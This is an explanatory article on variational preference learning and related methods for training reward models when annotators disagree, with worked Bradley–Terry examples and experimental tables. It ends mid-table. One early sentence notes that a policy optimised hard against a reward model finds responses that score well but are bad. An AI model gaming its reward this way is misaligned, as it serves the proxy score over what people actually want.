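# Variational preference learning: training reward models on people who disagree

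## How reward models are trained, and what it means for preferences to differ

Variational preference learning (VPL) is a method for training AI systems on the judgements of people who disagree. It is a variant of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a language model using people's comparisons between its answers. Ordinary RLHF fits one scoring rule to everybody's comparisons. VPL infers a few hidden numbers for each person from a handful of that person's choices, and its scoring rule depends on those numbers. Poddar, Wan and colleagues proposed the method in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) and tested it on simulated robots and language models.

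### The two stages of RLHF

A language model trained only on internet text continues whatever text it receives. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a large model that receives the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", supplies the name, and then continues with text about executive orders, gambling law and the calendar. Developers therefore train the model on examples of questions with good answers, so that it answers questions instead of just continuing the text, before they begin the two stages of RLHF.

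In the first stage, developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt and ask people which they prefer. They use these labels to train a reward model, usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and a response into a number. Training raises the number for the responses people chose and lowers it for the ones they rejected.

In the second stage the language model, which reinforcement learning researchers call the policy, generates new responses. The reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The score is only a stand-in for what people want, and a policy under enough pressure will find responses that score well and are bad. So developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

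maximise: average reward − τ × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and τ sets how much that movement costs.

The policy learns about people's preferences only through the reward model's score, so if the reward model loses the disagreement between people, the policy can't recover it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but the standard version still assumes one underlying reward.

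Lambert describes RLHF as now one of several parts of post-training, alongside reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. RLHF mostly handles style and the subtler preferences that are hard to quantify, and these are probably where people differ most.

### The Bradley–Terry formula

To get from comparisons to scores, a developer needs a rule that links the two. Almost everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses, the probability that a person chooses A over B is

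P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability.

If r(A) = 2 and r(B) = 1, then exp(2) is about 7.39, exp(1) is about 2.72, and the probability of choosing A is 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. Rewards of 102 and 101 give the same probability, because it depends only on the difference between the rewards. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

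Training uses the formula in reverse, fitting the rewards to the labels. Each label adds a loss of −log σ(reward of the chosen response − reward of the rejected one). If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, a label for A adds 0.31 and a label for B adds 1.31. If 73 of 100 labels for this pair favor A, the total loss is lowest when σ of the gap between the rewards equals 0.73, which is a gap of almost exactly 1.

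The effect of that gap on the policy depends on τ. The exact solution of the second stage, given in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(reward/τ) and rescales the results to sum to one. If A and B start out equally likely and τ is 1, the policy produces A 73% of the time, the same split as in the labels. If τ is 0.2, it produces A more than 99% of the time. A low τ can therefore nearly remove a 27% minority's preference from the output, even though τ does not depend on how many people hold each view.

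*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) points out that scoring each response with a single number also assumes that preferences are transitive. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must usually beat C.

### Three reasons why labels conflict

Where do the 27 labels for B come from? The formula fits several stories equally well.

When 73 of 100 people pick response A over response B, one possible explanation is that people are inconsistent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) sets out this reading, in which Bradley–Terry describes a noisy or unreliable labeller. Anyone would pick A about 73 times in 100, and pick B the rest of the time because of slips, haste or near-indifference. Another explanation is that 73 people would always pick A and 27 would always pick B, because they want different things. A third is that everyone may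 share the same taste, but the choice depends on something the label did not record. For example, they might all like detail at a desk and brevity on a phone, and 27 of them were on a phone.

Different causes of disagreement need different remedies. Collecting more labels averages out labelers' mistakes, but when people's tastes really differ, it only gives a more precise measure of how many people are on each side. If the disagreement comes from a circumstance that wasn't recorded, the developer needs to find out what it was.

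*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measures how often annotators disagree, using the individual labels from two datasets whose earlier releases had merged them into one verdict per pair. Four people compared each pair of responses in MultiPref, while three to five people rated each response from 1 to 5 in HelpSteer2. Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference.

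The researchers then sorted samples of these disagreements by cause, allowing several causes for each. Length was the most common, contributing to 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Underspecified prompts contributed to 20% and 22%. In one example, a user asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server (a database program). One response described itself as a robust and scalable server, and the other displayed a command prompt. Errors in the responses, which some annotators may miss or forgive, contributed to 14% and 24%.

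This is good evidence against treating all disagreement as noise, but weaker evidence of how much disagreement each of the three reasons explains. Sorting the disagreements required judgement, and the researchers who did it agreed with each other moderately (Cohen's kappa was just under 0.6). Comparing different annotators also does not show how often the same annotator would reverse a choice on a second look. Nor does a disagreement about length prove a lasting difference in taste, since someone who wants a short answer about jewellery may want a long one about a tenancy agreement.

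Separating the reasons people's preferences differ requires several judgements from the same person. In their survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) note that repeated observations help to distinguish disagreement between people from change within one person. VPL also needs a set of comparisons from the same annotator, which Poddar and colleagues call its only extra requirement over standard RLHF. But its hidden variable describes a person, so the method may treat a user whose wishes change from task to task much like a careless one.

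### What "multimodal" means

MultiPref includes a prompt about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, with one response of 356 words and another of 53. Suppose that half of all readers want answers of about 50 words and the other half want about 350. The distribution of preferred lengths then has two peaks. Statisticians call each peak a mode, and they call a distribution with more than one mode multimodal. The average preferred length is 200 words, which suits hardly anyone. If most readers had instead wanted close to 200 words, the same average would have suited most of them.

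Preferences are multimodal when they cluster around several peaks across a population. In AI, the word more commonly describes systems that handle images or sound as well as text, an unrelated sense that Wu and Bodhwani use.

Poddar and colleagues use "unimodal" for the assumption that everyone's preferences come from one reward function, with random noise on top. This is stricter than assuming a single peak, since readers whose preferred lengths are spread around 200 words do not share exactly the same reward. Assuming that they do causes a small error in that case, but a large one when there are two peaks. If readers are split evenly over the necklace answers, a single Bradley–Terry reward gives both answers the same score, just as it would for a population that did not care about length.

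### Hidden variables, and guessing them

If developers knew which readers liked short answers, they could train one reward model for each group. Usually they do not know, and the groups may not match any named category. Statisticians handle this with a hidden or latent variable, an unobserved quantity that would explain the observations. In VPL, it is a short list of numbers for each person, written z. The reward becomes r(y, z), the score of response y for a person of type z, and the Bradley–Terry formula is otherwise unchanged. VPL does not fix the meaning of z in advance, but Poddar and colleagues suggest that it could reflect someone's lived experience or the style of answer they like.

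The prior is a developer's expectation about z before seeing any of a person's choices, and the posterior is the updated expectation after seeing some. Suppose half of readers are of the short type and half of the long type, and that each type picks its favoured length nine times in ten. The prior probability that a new reader is of the short type is then 50%. If the reader picks the short answer once, Bayes' rule gives a posterior of 90%, and after three short picks it is 99.9%. Two short picks and one long one give 90% again. The long pick lowers the probability, but the reader is still much more likely to be of the short type. A model with a hidden variable can therefore allow for both inconsistent choices and differences in taste.

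With two types, the calculation is a sum of two terms. In VPL, z can take a continuous range of values in many dimensions, and a neural network links z to a person's choices. The sum therefore becomes an integral over every possible z, and no formula gives its value. Training would require computing that integral for every person, and again each time the reward network changed, which would take too much computation in practice.

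Variational inference replaces the exact posterior with an approximation that is easier to compute. The developer picks a simple family of distributions and looks for the member closest to the true posterior. VPL uses Gaussians, which are bell curves fully described by a centre and a spread. A second neural network, the encoder, finds the approximation by taking in one person's labelled comparisons and outputting a centre and a spread for z. The encoder and reward model train together on an objective that favours values of z that help predict the person's choices and penalises moving away from the prior.

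Once the model is trained, a new user answers a few comparisons (Poddar and colleagues picture a survey of two to eight questions), the encoder uses the answers to produce a distribution over z, and the reward model adapts to that user with no further training.

Wu and Bodhwani warn that z can predict well without corresponding to a stable value, a community or any real social group. They want people to check any interpretation researchers give it.

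### Three aims within pluralistic alignment

VPL is part of pluralistic alignment, a wider effort to make AI systems serve people whose values and preferences differ. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object that RLHF fits a model to the average preference and treats human variation as noise. They distinguish three things a pluralistic model might do instead, which Wu and Bodhwani illustrate with the question of whether a city should expand car-free streets.

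A model with Overton pluralism would set out all the reasonable positions, such as expanding the streets broadly, expanding them with exemptions, or keeping access as it is. (The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that the public considers acceptable.) Under steerable pluralism, the model answers faithfully from a given perspective, such as the view that access for people with limited mobility comes first. Under distributional pluralism, the model gives each answer as often as the people it represents would. If half of a city's residents favour broad expansion, a model that represents them should give that answer half the time.

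All three kinds of pluralism require someone to make a difficult decision. For Overton pluralism, they must decide which answers count as reasonable, and a poor choice produces false balance. For distributional pluralism, they must choose a target population, and the model reproduces that population's harmful opinions in proportion to how common they are. For steerable pluralism, they must exclude some perspectives, and broad labels for the rest can encourage stereotypes. The three aims can also conflict, and Sorensen and colleagues doubt that one model can always meet them all.

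They did find signs that current training moves models away from the distributional aim. They compared models' answers with those of people in the United States on the same survey questions. For the base version of Google's Gemma 7B, the distance from the human distribution of answers was 0.36, where zero is a perfect match. For the version with alignment training, it was 0.52. The distance also increased in most of the other pairs of models they tested, though comparing released models cannot show which step of the training was responsible.

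VPL serves the steerable aim. It conditions the reward, and therefore the policy, on a particular user, using an inferred z instead of a named perspective. Sorensen and colleagues list learned representations of individual users among the ways to steer a model. Wu and Bodhwani treat personalisation for individuals as related to pluralistic alignment but separate from it, because accurate predictions for each user do not establish that a system covers the views of a population. A VPL system could, for example, suit every user without showing any of them what the others think.

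## Why a single reward averages disagreement away

Suppose that 70% of a chatbot's users mildly prefer response A, and the other 30% strongly prefer response B. For the majority, A has a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0. For the minority, B has a reward of 5 and A a reward of 0. Everyone chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula using their own rewards, so a majority user picks A 73.1% of the time and a minority user picks it 0.7% of the time. The developer pools the labels without recording who gave them. A's share is then

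0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.007 = 0.514

A single reward fits these labels best when it scores A 0.055 higher than B, because σ(0.055) is 0.514. The second stage of RLHF can amplify this small difference. If τ is 0.05 and the two responses start out equally likely, the policy produces A 75% of the time.

Yet B is the better answer on average. Its average reward is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, while A's is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7.

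The fit goes wrong because it averages people's choice probabilities, while the developer wanted the average of their rewards. The average rewards are 0.7 for A and 1.5 for B, and someone with those rewards would pick A only 31% of the time. The two calculations differ because the logistic function flattens out at both ends instead of being a straight line. Minority users already pick B 99.3% of the time, so if B were worth 50 to them instead of 5, A's overall share would only fall from 51.4% to 51.2%.

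The labels carry some information about strength, because people with weak preferences contradict themselves more often. If A were worth less than 0.90 to the majority, B would win most of the comparisons. But B has the higher average reward unless A is worth more than 2.14 to them. Between those two values, the fitted reward ranks A above B, which is the wrong order for a developer who wants the highest average.

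Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) argue in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* for seeking the highest average reward, partly on technical grounds. Only differences between rewards affect the labels, so adding any constant to one group's rewards would fit the labels equally well. An average would still rank the responses the same way after that change, but a rule that protects the worst-off group, as MaxMin-RLHF aims to do, might not. The researchers add that the choice is ultimately social and political.

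### Indifference, majority rule or compromise

If two groups of equal size have opposite and equally strong preferences, the fitted reward gap between the answers is zero, as with the two necklace answers. Training then doesn't push the policy toward either answer, so whichever one the starting model was more likely to give remains more likely.

With unequal groups, the result is closer to a vote. If the 70% always chose A and the 30% always chose B, the fitted reward gap would be 0.85, and a low τ would nearly remove B from the output. The gap would be the same however much the minority had at stake, because they already choose B every time.

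Once there is a third response, a reward model can score a compromise that nobody wants as highly as the answers readers prefer. Reward models are neural networks, which tend to give similar scores to similar text. Suppose the developer only compares 50-word and 350-word necklace answers, and the two tie. A smooth reward function that gives both lengths the same score will probably give a 200-word answer much the same score, although no reader wants that length. Labels on 200-word answers could fix this. If readers give a reward of 4 to their favourite length and 0 to every other, the 200-word answer wins only 26% of its comparisons, and a flexible reward model will learn to give it a lower score.

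But sometimes the middle option wins even when people have compared it with everything else. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally large groups of readers:

| | Short summary | Medium summary | Long summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Second group | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Third group | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

When the medium summary is compared with either alternative, two of the three groups mildly prefer it and one strongly prefers the alternative. The medium summary wins 50.3% of the comparisons, so DPO ranks it first even though it has the lowest average reward.

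Disagreement gets averaged away even though a single reward function can have more than one peak. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, simulated a single annotator whose preferences had two peaks, and a small network trained on 32,768 comparisons recovered both. Bradley–Terry can therefore model one person who likes both short and long answers, but problems arise when the two peaks belong to different people.

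### Preference learning as a Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what they call hidden context, meaning anything that affects a label but does not reach the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, mood or instructions. They prove that, with more than two responses, a Bradley–Terry reward trained on such data ranks the responses by their Borda count, an old voting rule.

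In a Borda count election, voters rank the candidates, and a candidate gets one point each time a voter ranks a rival below it. In preference learning, the Borda count of a response is the average probability that it wins against the other responses.

During training, each win raises a response's reward and each loss lowers it, with a larger change when the current rewards made that result unlikely. Training stops when these changes cancel, which happens when the formula predicts as many wins for each response as it actually had. Since a higher reward means more predicted wins, the response with more actual wins ends up with the higher reward.

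The theorem requires that the developer draw pairs uniformly at random, have unlimited labels, and allow the reward function to give any response any score. Siththaranjan and colleagues include a small penalty on large rewards so that a solution always exists, but *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reaches the same ranking without the penalty. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) also credits the equivalence to work from 2009, before the mathematics was applied to chatbots.

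Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the result with a hypothetical company whose chatbot helps high school students apply to college. The company asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather see something else. If these customers make up 80% of users, the grant information loses 80% of its comparisons, and RLHF trains the chatbot to mention it less. Most users gain slightly, but the low-income students lose advice they need to work out how to pay for college.

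The size of that loss doesn't matter because, as Siththaranjan and colleagues show, one can also calculate the Borda count by turning each person's rewards into percentiles and averaging these across people. Grant information might be worth more to a low-income student than everything else the chatbot could offer combined, but its percentile still can't go above 100. The researchers don't consider this entirely bad, since a system that caters to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

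"Majority rule" accurately describes the reward model's ranking only when there are two responses. In another of their examples, X is worth 10 to 60% of people and nothing to the rest, Y is worth 3 to 90% of people and 1 to the rest, and Z is worth 2 to everybody. X has the highest average value and beats both Y and Z 60% of the time. But Y beats Z 90% of the time, which brings Y's average win rate up to 65%, against 60% for X, so the reward model ranks Y first.

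If each person's deviation from the average reward is independent random noise with the same distribution for every response, the Borda ranking and the average-reward ranking are the same. So ordinary RLHF copes with many kinds of careless labelling, but it has trouble when people disagree much more about some responses than about others.

**Which pairs get compared.** Real datasets do not sample pairs uniformly, and Shirali and colleagues show how much this can matter. Suppose there are two groups of equal size. One gives responses P, Q and R rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other gives them 3, 9 and 4. If R makes up 2% of the sampled responses and P and Q share the rest equally, DPO ranks Q above P. If R makes up 4%, DPO ranks P above Q. Both groups' preferences are the same in each case, and more data would not settle which ranking is right.

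They also used answers to 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions to estimate rewards for political groups. For 20% of the questions, changing how often each option appeared in comparisons changed the Borda ranking, and for 136 of them it changed the winner. One question, put to 5,101 people, was how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four answers ranging from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The Borda winner was the third answer on the scale, although every group ranked it second or third. The answer with the highest average reward was "not at all likely". Because the rewards were calculated from survey answers, these results show that the problem can arise with realistic opinions, but not how often it arises in chatbot data.

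**Restricted reward functions.** If the reward function can't score each response independently, the result can be worse than a Borda count. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) studies rewards that are weighted sums of a response's features. Such a reward can rank a response below one that everybody likes less, which an unrestricted Bradley–Terry reward never does. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains the construction, which uses two almost identical responses. Their scores must also be almost identical, so ranking them in the wrong order adds almost nothing to the training loss, and the other pairs determine the weights. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers an algorithm that makes fewer of these errors than the standard fit. A large neural network is much more flexible than a weighted sum, but still not completely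 unrestricted.

Voters can gain from lying under a Borda count, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators have the same incentive. An annotator whose favourite answer has one serious rival can help the favourite by labelling the rival as worse than answers they actually like less.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) treats a training loss as a voting rule, whether or not the developer meant to choose one.

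In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) describe the single reward as belonging to a "mythical" user and ask how well a policy trained for that user serves the real ones. Their measure, distortion, is the best achievable average utility divided by the trained policy's average utility. In the opening example, a policy that always produces A has a distortion of 1.5 / 0.7, or about 2.1.

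Their bounds depend on how sharply people's choices respond to differences in utility. They put all utilities between 0 and 1 and multiply the differences by a sharpness, s, before applying the logistic function. In the opening example, s is 5. If each user gives only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below 2.5 at that sharpness, and for large s the limit is about s/2. RLHF's worst case is at least about s, roughly twice as bad, and it can grow exponentially with s when developers also keep the policy close to its starting point. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats head-to-head, has a worst case of about s/2 with or without that constraint. These are all worst cases, and distortion may be much lower in real populations.

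### Why anonymous labels hide groups

A developer who has only one anonymous label per person can't detect the disagreement and correct for it. Suppose half of the population chooses A 90% of the time and the other half chooses it 10% of the time. A wins 50% of the comparisons, as it would if everyone were indifferent and chose at random. No algorithm can tell the divided population from the indifferent one, because both produce the same data.

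Suppose each person labels the pair twice, choosing independently each time according to their own taste. Someone who chooses A 90% of the time gives the same answer twice with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and so does someone who chooses A 10% of the time. In the indifferent population, two labels from one person agree only 50% of the time. The developer can tell from the higher agreement that people's tastes differ, but still does not know which groups exist or what they want.

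The pairs of labels also measure how large the disagreement is. Both labels favour A 41% of the time in the divided population and 25% of the time in the indifferent one. The difference, 0.16, is the variance between people in the probability of choosing A. Each group is 0.4 away from the average of 0.5, and 0.4 squared is 0.16. Shirali and colleagues prove that standard estimation methods can't recover the variance in people's rewards from anonymous labels. They estimate it from pairs of labels given by the same person, and add a correction to DPO. In a small simulation, the correction moved the policy away from a compromise and towards the responses with the highest average reward.

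A developer probably shouldn't ask people the same question twice, because an indifferent person who remembers their first answer may repeat it and seem to have a firm opinion. It is better to ask about two different pairs that depend on the same taste, such as two choices between a short and a long answer.

Comparisons can't recover the average reward either. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two populations in which A is worth 0 to everyone. In the first, B is worth 3 to half of the people and −1 to the other half, for an average of 1. In the second, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, for an average of −1. If people always choose what they prefer, both populations split evenly between A and B, even though B has the higher average reward in the first and the lower in the second. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to any choice rule whose probabilities change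 continuously with the rewards, including Bradley–Terry.

These proofs show that no method always works, but anonymous data can still contain evidence of disagreement. With three or more responses, a mixed population can be detectable because a mixture of Bradley–Terry choosers does not itself follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose half of the people give A, B and C rewards of 4, 2 and 0, and the other half have no preference. A beats B 69% of the time, and B beats C 69% of the time. A single reward that matches both figures predicts that A beats C 83% of the time, but the true figure is 74%. A developer who is confident about how individuals choose could infer from this mismatch that the population is mixed. Dumoulin and colleagues give a toy case where the right model of annotators recovers two groups without knowing who gave which label. But individuals who don't follow Bradley–Terry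 could produce the same mismatch, so the inference depends on assuming that they do.

Shirali and colleagues show that if the developer had labels from every group on every pair, they could learn the policy with the best average reward by training only on the pairs where all the groups agree. For one user from each group in the opening example, the odds of both choosing A, as against both choosing B, are e¹ × e⁻⁵, or about 1 to 55. The two users usually disagree, but when they agree they nearly always choose B, because multiplying the odds adds the two groups' reward differences.

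They tested this by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta, on chat data that they relabelled for three simulated groups with different tastes in length. A reward model trained on anonymous labels ranked 89.6% of test pairs in the same order as the true average reward. Training on unanimous labels raised this to 93.9%, and raised the figure for DPO from 67.4% to 71.7%. However, they redrew the labels for each pair until the groups agreed, so the comparison doesn't account for the labels a real project would have to throw away. They also prove that, with more than three groups of Bradley–Terry choosers, any direct method of this kind that is guaranteed to find the right policy has to discard the disagreements. They suggest instead training a separate reward model for each group and averaging the scores, which takes more computation and storage.

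### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues take a more modest approach, called distributional preference learning (DPL). A DPL model gives each response a distribution of scores instead of the single score an ordinary reward model gives. A wide distribution is a sign that hidden context affects how people judge the response.

There are two versions. In the mean-and-variance version, the network outputs a mean μ and a variance v for each response, which together define a bell curve. The probability that A beats B is the chance that a random draw from A's curve is higher than a draw from B's:

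P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(v_A + v_B))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function. In the categorical version, the network spreads probability over ten evenly spaced scores from 0 to 1. The probability that A beats B is again the chance that A's draw is higher, with ties counting as half. Unlike a bell curve, this distribution can have more than one peak, so it can represent a response that some people love and others hate.

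Neither version requires a record of who gave which label. With anonymous labels, the model can't detect disagreement from a single pair, because if A and B have the same mean, the formula gives 50% whatever the variances are. Over many comparisons, though, a contested response will lose to weak answers and beat strong ones more often than its mean would suggest, and the model can fit this pattern by giving the response a larger variance. This requires plenty of other responses to compare it with, and people must agree about at least some of them.

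Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrated the method with a small simulation, using responses numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, everyone's utility for a response equals its number. From 0.8 upwards, half of the people get twice the number and the other half get nothing, so the average utility still equals the number. The response at 0.9 has a higher average utility than the one at 0.79, but it wins only about 50% of its comparisons, while the one at 0.79 wins about 89%. Ordinary preference learning ranked the responses by win rate, as the theorem predicts. DPL gave high variances to the responses above 0.8.

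Their larger experiment used a public dataset in which annotators judged some pairs of chatbot responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, so the criterion was the hidden context. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model, as a reward model, and then scored 187 pairs, each with a safe response and a harmful response to the same harmful request. They also measured how often each model agreed with human helpfulness judgements on ordinary requests. The "risk-averse" rows score each response by the 1st percentile of its distribution instead of the mean.

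| Reward model | Training labels | Preferred the harmful response | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| DPL, mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| DPL, mean and variance, risk-averse | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| DPL, categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| DPL, categorical, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

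DPL alone did slightly worse than the standard model. The improvement came from the risk-averse scoring, which penalises responses that are good by one criterion and bad by the other. With the categorical version, the count fell substantially, from 47 of the 187 pairs for the standard model to 25. With the mean-and-variance version, it fell from 47 to 38, which is less convincing in a sample of this size.

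DPL also detected the hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the responses themselves. A lower r² means more hidden context. The mean-and-variance version gave 0.89 with helpfulness labels, 0.77 with harmlessness labels and 0.53 with both. The categorical version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. As expected, both versions gave their lowest r² when the criteria were mixed. But the categorical version's r² for harmlessness labels alone is the same as the mean-and-variance version's for the mixture, so a developer with one dataset would struggle to interpret a single r².

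The researchers made the conflict sharper than it was in the original data, where harmful requests mostly had harmlessness labels and ordinary requests mostly had helpfulness labels. A reward model could therefore infer the criterion from the request. To prevent this, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as the human annotators, its labels matched theirs 63% of the time. The researchers tested only which response the reward models preferred and did not train a chatbot on the scores.

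DPL has a more basic limitation for serving people who disagree. It gives each response its own distribution of scores and samples from each independently, so it can't link a high score for one response to a low score for another. If half of readers want short answers and half want long ones, DPL can show that both kinds are controversial, but not that the readers who like one dislike the other. Poddar and colleagues, who use DPL as a baseline for VPL, similarly object that it captures uncertainty about the reward but cannot predict a particular user's reward.

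DPL also does not separate disagreement between people from inconsistency within one person, since Siththaranjan and colleagues deliberately count both as hidden context. Risk-averse scoring suits harmful requests better than matters of taste. With the necklace answers, it could favour a 200-word answer that nobody minds over the two lengths people want.

### MixDPO: preferences of different strengths

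The opening example went wrong because one group cared more than the other. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, start from this kind of difference. Ordinary DPO multiplies the gap between two responses by a fixed number before applying the logistic function. The number plays the same part as the sharpness s in the work on distortion, and a higher value means that people choose more decisively. MixDPO lets s vary from one comparison to another:

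P(A over B) = average over s of σ(s × gap)

The idea comes from mixed logit, a model that economists have used since the 1970s to study choices such as how people travel to work. Training fits the distribution of s along with the policy. Imai and colleagues try two families of distribution that allow only positive values, the log-normal and the gamma. The log-normal version estimates the average from 16 random draws and takes 1.02 times as long to train as DPO. The gamma version has an exact formula for the average, but evaluating it raises the training time to 1.1 times that of DPO.

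They trained two small language models, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.2-1B, on three sets of human comparisons. PRISM has more than 1,500 annotators and includes conversations about values and controversies. Community Alignment has annotators from several cultures, although they only used its English examples. Anthropic HH comes from about 115 annotators who judged helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4-Turbo then compared the trained models' answers with those of the same models before preference training. Their main results give the percentage of comparisons that each trained model won:

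| Dataset and model | DPO | MixDPO, log-normal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia | 51.1 | 59.6 | 62.3 |
| PRISM, Llama | 65.0 | 67.6 | 67.9 |
| Community Alignment, Pythia | 35.9 | 41.2 | 47.6 |
| Community Alignment, Llama | 70.7 | 70.8 | 67.5 |
| Anthropic HH, Pythia | 69.3 | 71.7 | 58.2 |
| Anthropic HH, Llama | 71.6 | 73.8 | 54.9 |

The gamma version achieves the headline gain of 11.2 points on PRISM with Pythia, but it loses a statistically significant 11 to 17 points on Anthropic HH. The log-normal version is safer, but its only significant gain is on PRISM with Pythia.

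The paper's appendix has a second set of results for the same methods, which differ from those in the main table. DPO's win rate on PRISM with Pythia is 58.7% there, which cuts the gamma version's gain to about 5 points and the log-normal version's to about 2. On Anthropic HH with Pythia, the log-normal version now loses to DPO by 4 points. The appendix also includes a log-normal version whose distribution stays fixed during training. It won 63.5% on PRISM with Pythia, compared with 61.0% for the version that learned its distribution at the main learning rate. In the same test, learning the distribution raised the gamma version's win rate from 49.7% to 64.0%. The baseline alone differs by more than 7 points between the two sets of results, so most of the gains in the main table are too small to rely on.

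The evidence on measuring variation looks better. Imai and colleagues tracked the variance of s during training. It shrank quickly on Anthropic HH and stayed higher on PRISM and Community Alignment, as expected from how the datasets were made. This order was broadly the same across several base models, so a developer could use the learned variance as a rough gauge of how varied a dataset is. The PRISM-trained Pythia models also favoured the responses annotators had chosen more strongly than DPO did, or about as strongly, for every age, gender, education and employment group.

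But MixDPO models how strongly people feel about a shared idea of quality, and Imai and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out disagreement over what quality is. A positive s can widen or narrow A's lead over B, but it can't reverse it. For the evenly split necklace readers, MixDPO scores the two answers equally, just as a single Bradley–Terry reward does. Economists sometimes use distributions that also allow negative values, which would let some people's preferences run the other way. Even then, the model would describe only the population as a whole, and the developer still couldn't tell which answer a particular reader wants.

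## Variational preference learning step by step

Poddar and colleagues write VPL's personalised reward as r(s, z). For a language model, s is a prompt together with one response. For a robot, it is a state, such as a position in a maze. The hidden vector z stays the same across all of one person's choices. Someone of type z picks A over B with probability

P(A over B, given z) = σ(r(A, z) − r(B, z))

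If the developer does not know z, the best available prediction is an average over the types in the population:

P(A over B) = ∫ σ(r(A, z) − r(B, z)) p(z) dz

Here p(z) is the prior, which describes how common each type is. The chatbot example with a 70% majority used the same calculation for two types, 0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.007. With a continuous z, every point is a slightly different type, and the integral adds up their choice probabilities, weighted by how common each type is. Statisticians call this a continuous mixture.

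For several labels from one person, the formula multiplies the probabilities before averaging:

P(all of the labels) = ∫ σ(gap 1) × σ(gap 2) × … × p(z) dz

where each gap is the reward difference in favour of the response the person chose. The multiplication happens inside the integral because the same z lies behind every label. Suppose that half of readers choose a concise answer over a detailed one 90% of the time, and the other half choose it 10% of the time. Three concise choices from one reader then have a probability of 0.5 × 0.729 + 0.5 × 0.001, or 36.5%. Three concise choices from three strangers have a probability of only 12.5%. VPL learns about types from this tendency of people to agree with themselves.

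### One bell curve, two groups of people

The usual prior is a standard Gaussian, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in every dimension. This seems an odd choice for a method meant to handle preferences with several peaks, because a Gaussian has only one.

But the prior only describes how z is distributed, and the reward network can turn a single bell curve of z values into two groups with distinct preferences. Suppose z is a single number, and the reward gap in favour of the concise answer is 2.2 × tanh(10z), where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Almost everyone with a positive z then has a gap close to 2.2 and chooses the concise answer 90% of the time, while almost everyone with a negative z chooses it 10% of the time. Only the 8% of people whose z is within 0.1 of zero choose their favourite less than 84% of the time.

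Developers can also change the prior. In their robot experiments, Poddar and colleagues found that adjusting the prior's mean and spread during training improved performance and stability. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (Koo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a prior with several peaks. The paper deals with federated learning, in which each user's labels stay on that user's device, so no device has much data. The prior for each user is a weighted mixture of the distributions that other devices have inferred for their users. Each device learns its own weights, so that users with similar preferences count for more.

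### Inferring a reader's type by hand

With two groups, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a reader belongs to each one without a neural network. In the earlier example, readers who liked short answers chose the concise answer 90% of the time, and readers who liked long answers chose it 10% of the time. Each concise choice therefore multiplies the odds that a reader belongs to the concise group by nine, and each detailed choice divides them by nine.

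| Concise choices so far | Odds of the concise group | Posterior probability | Chance that the next choice is concise |
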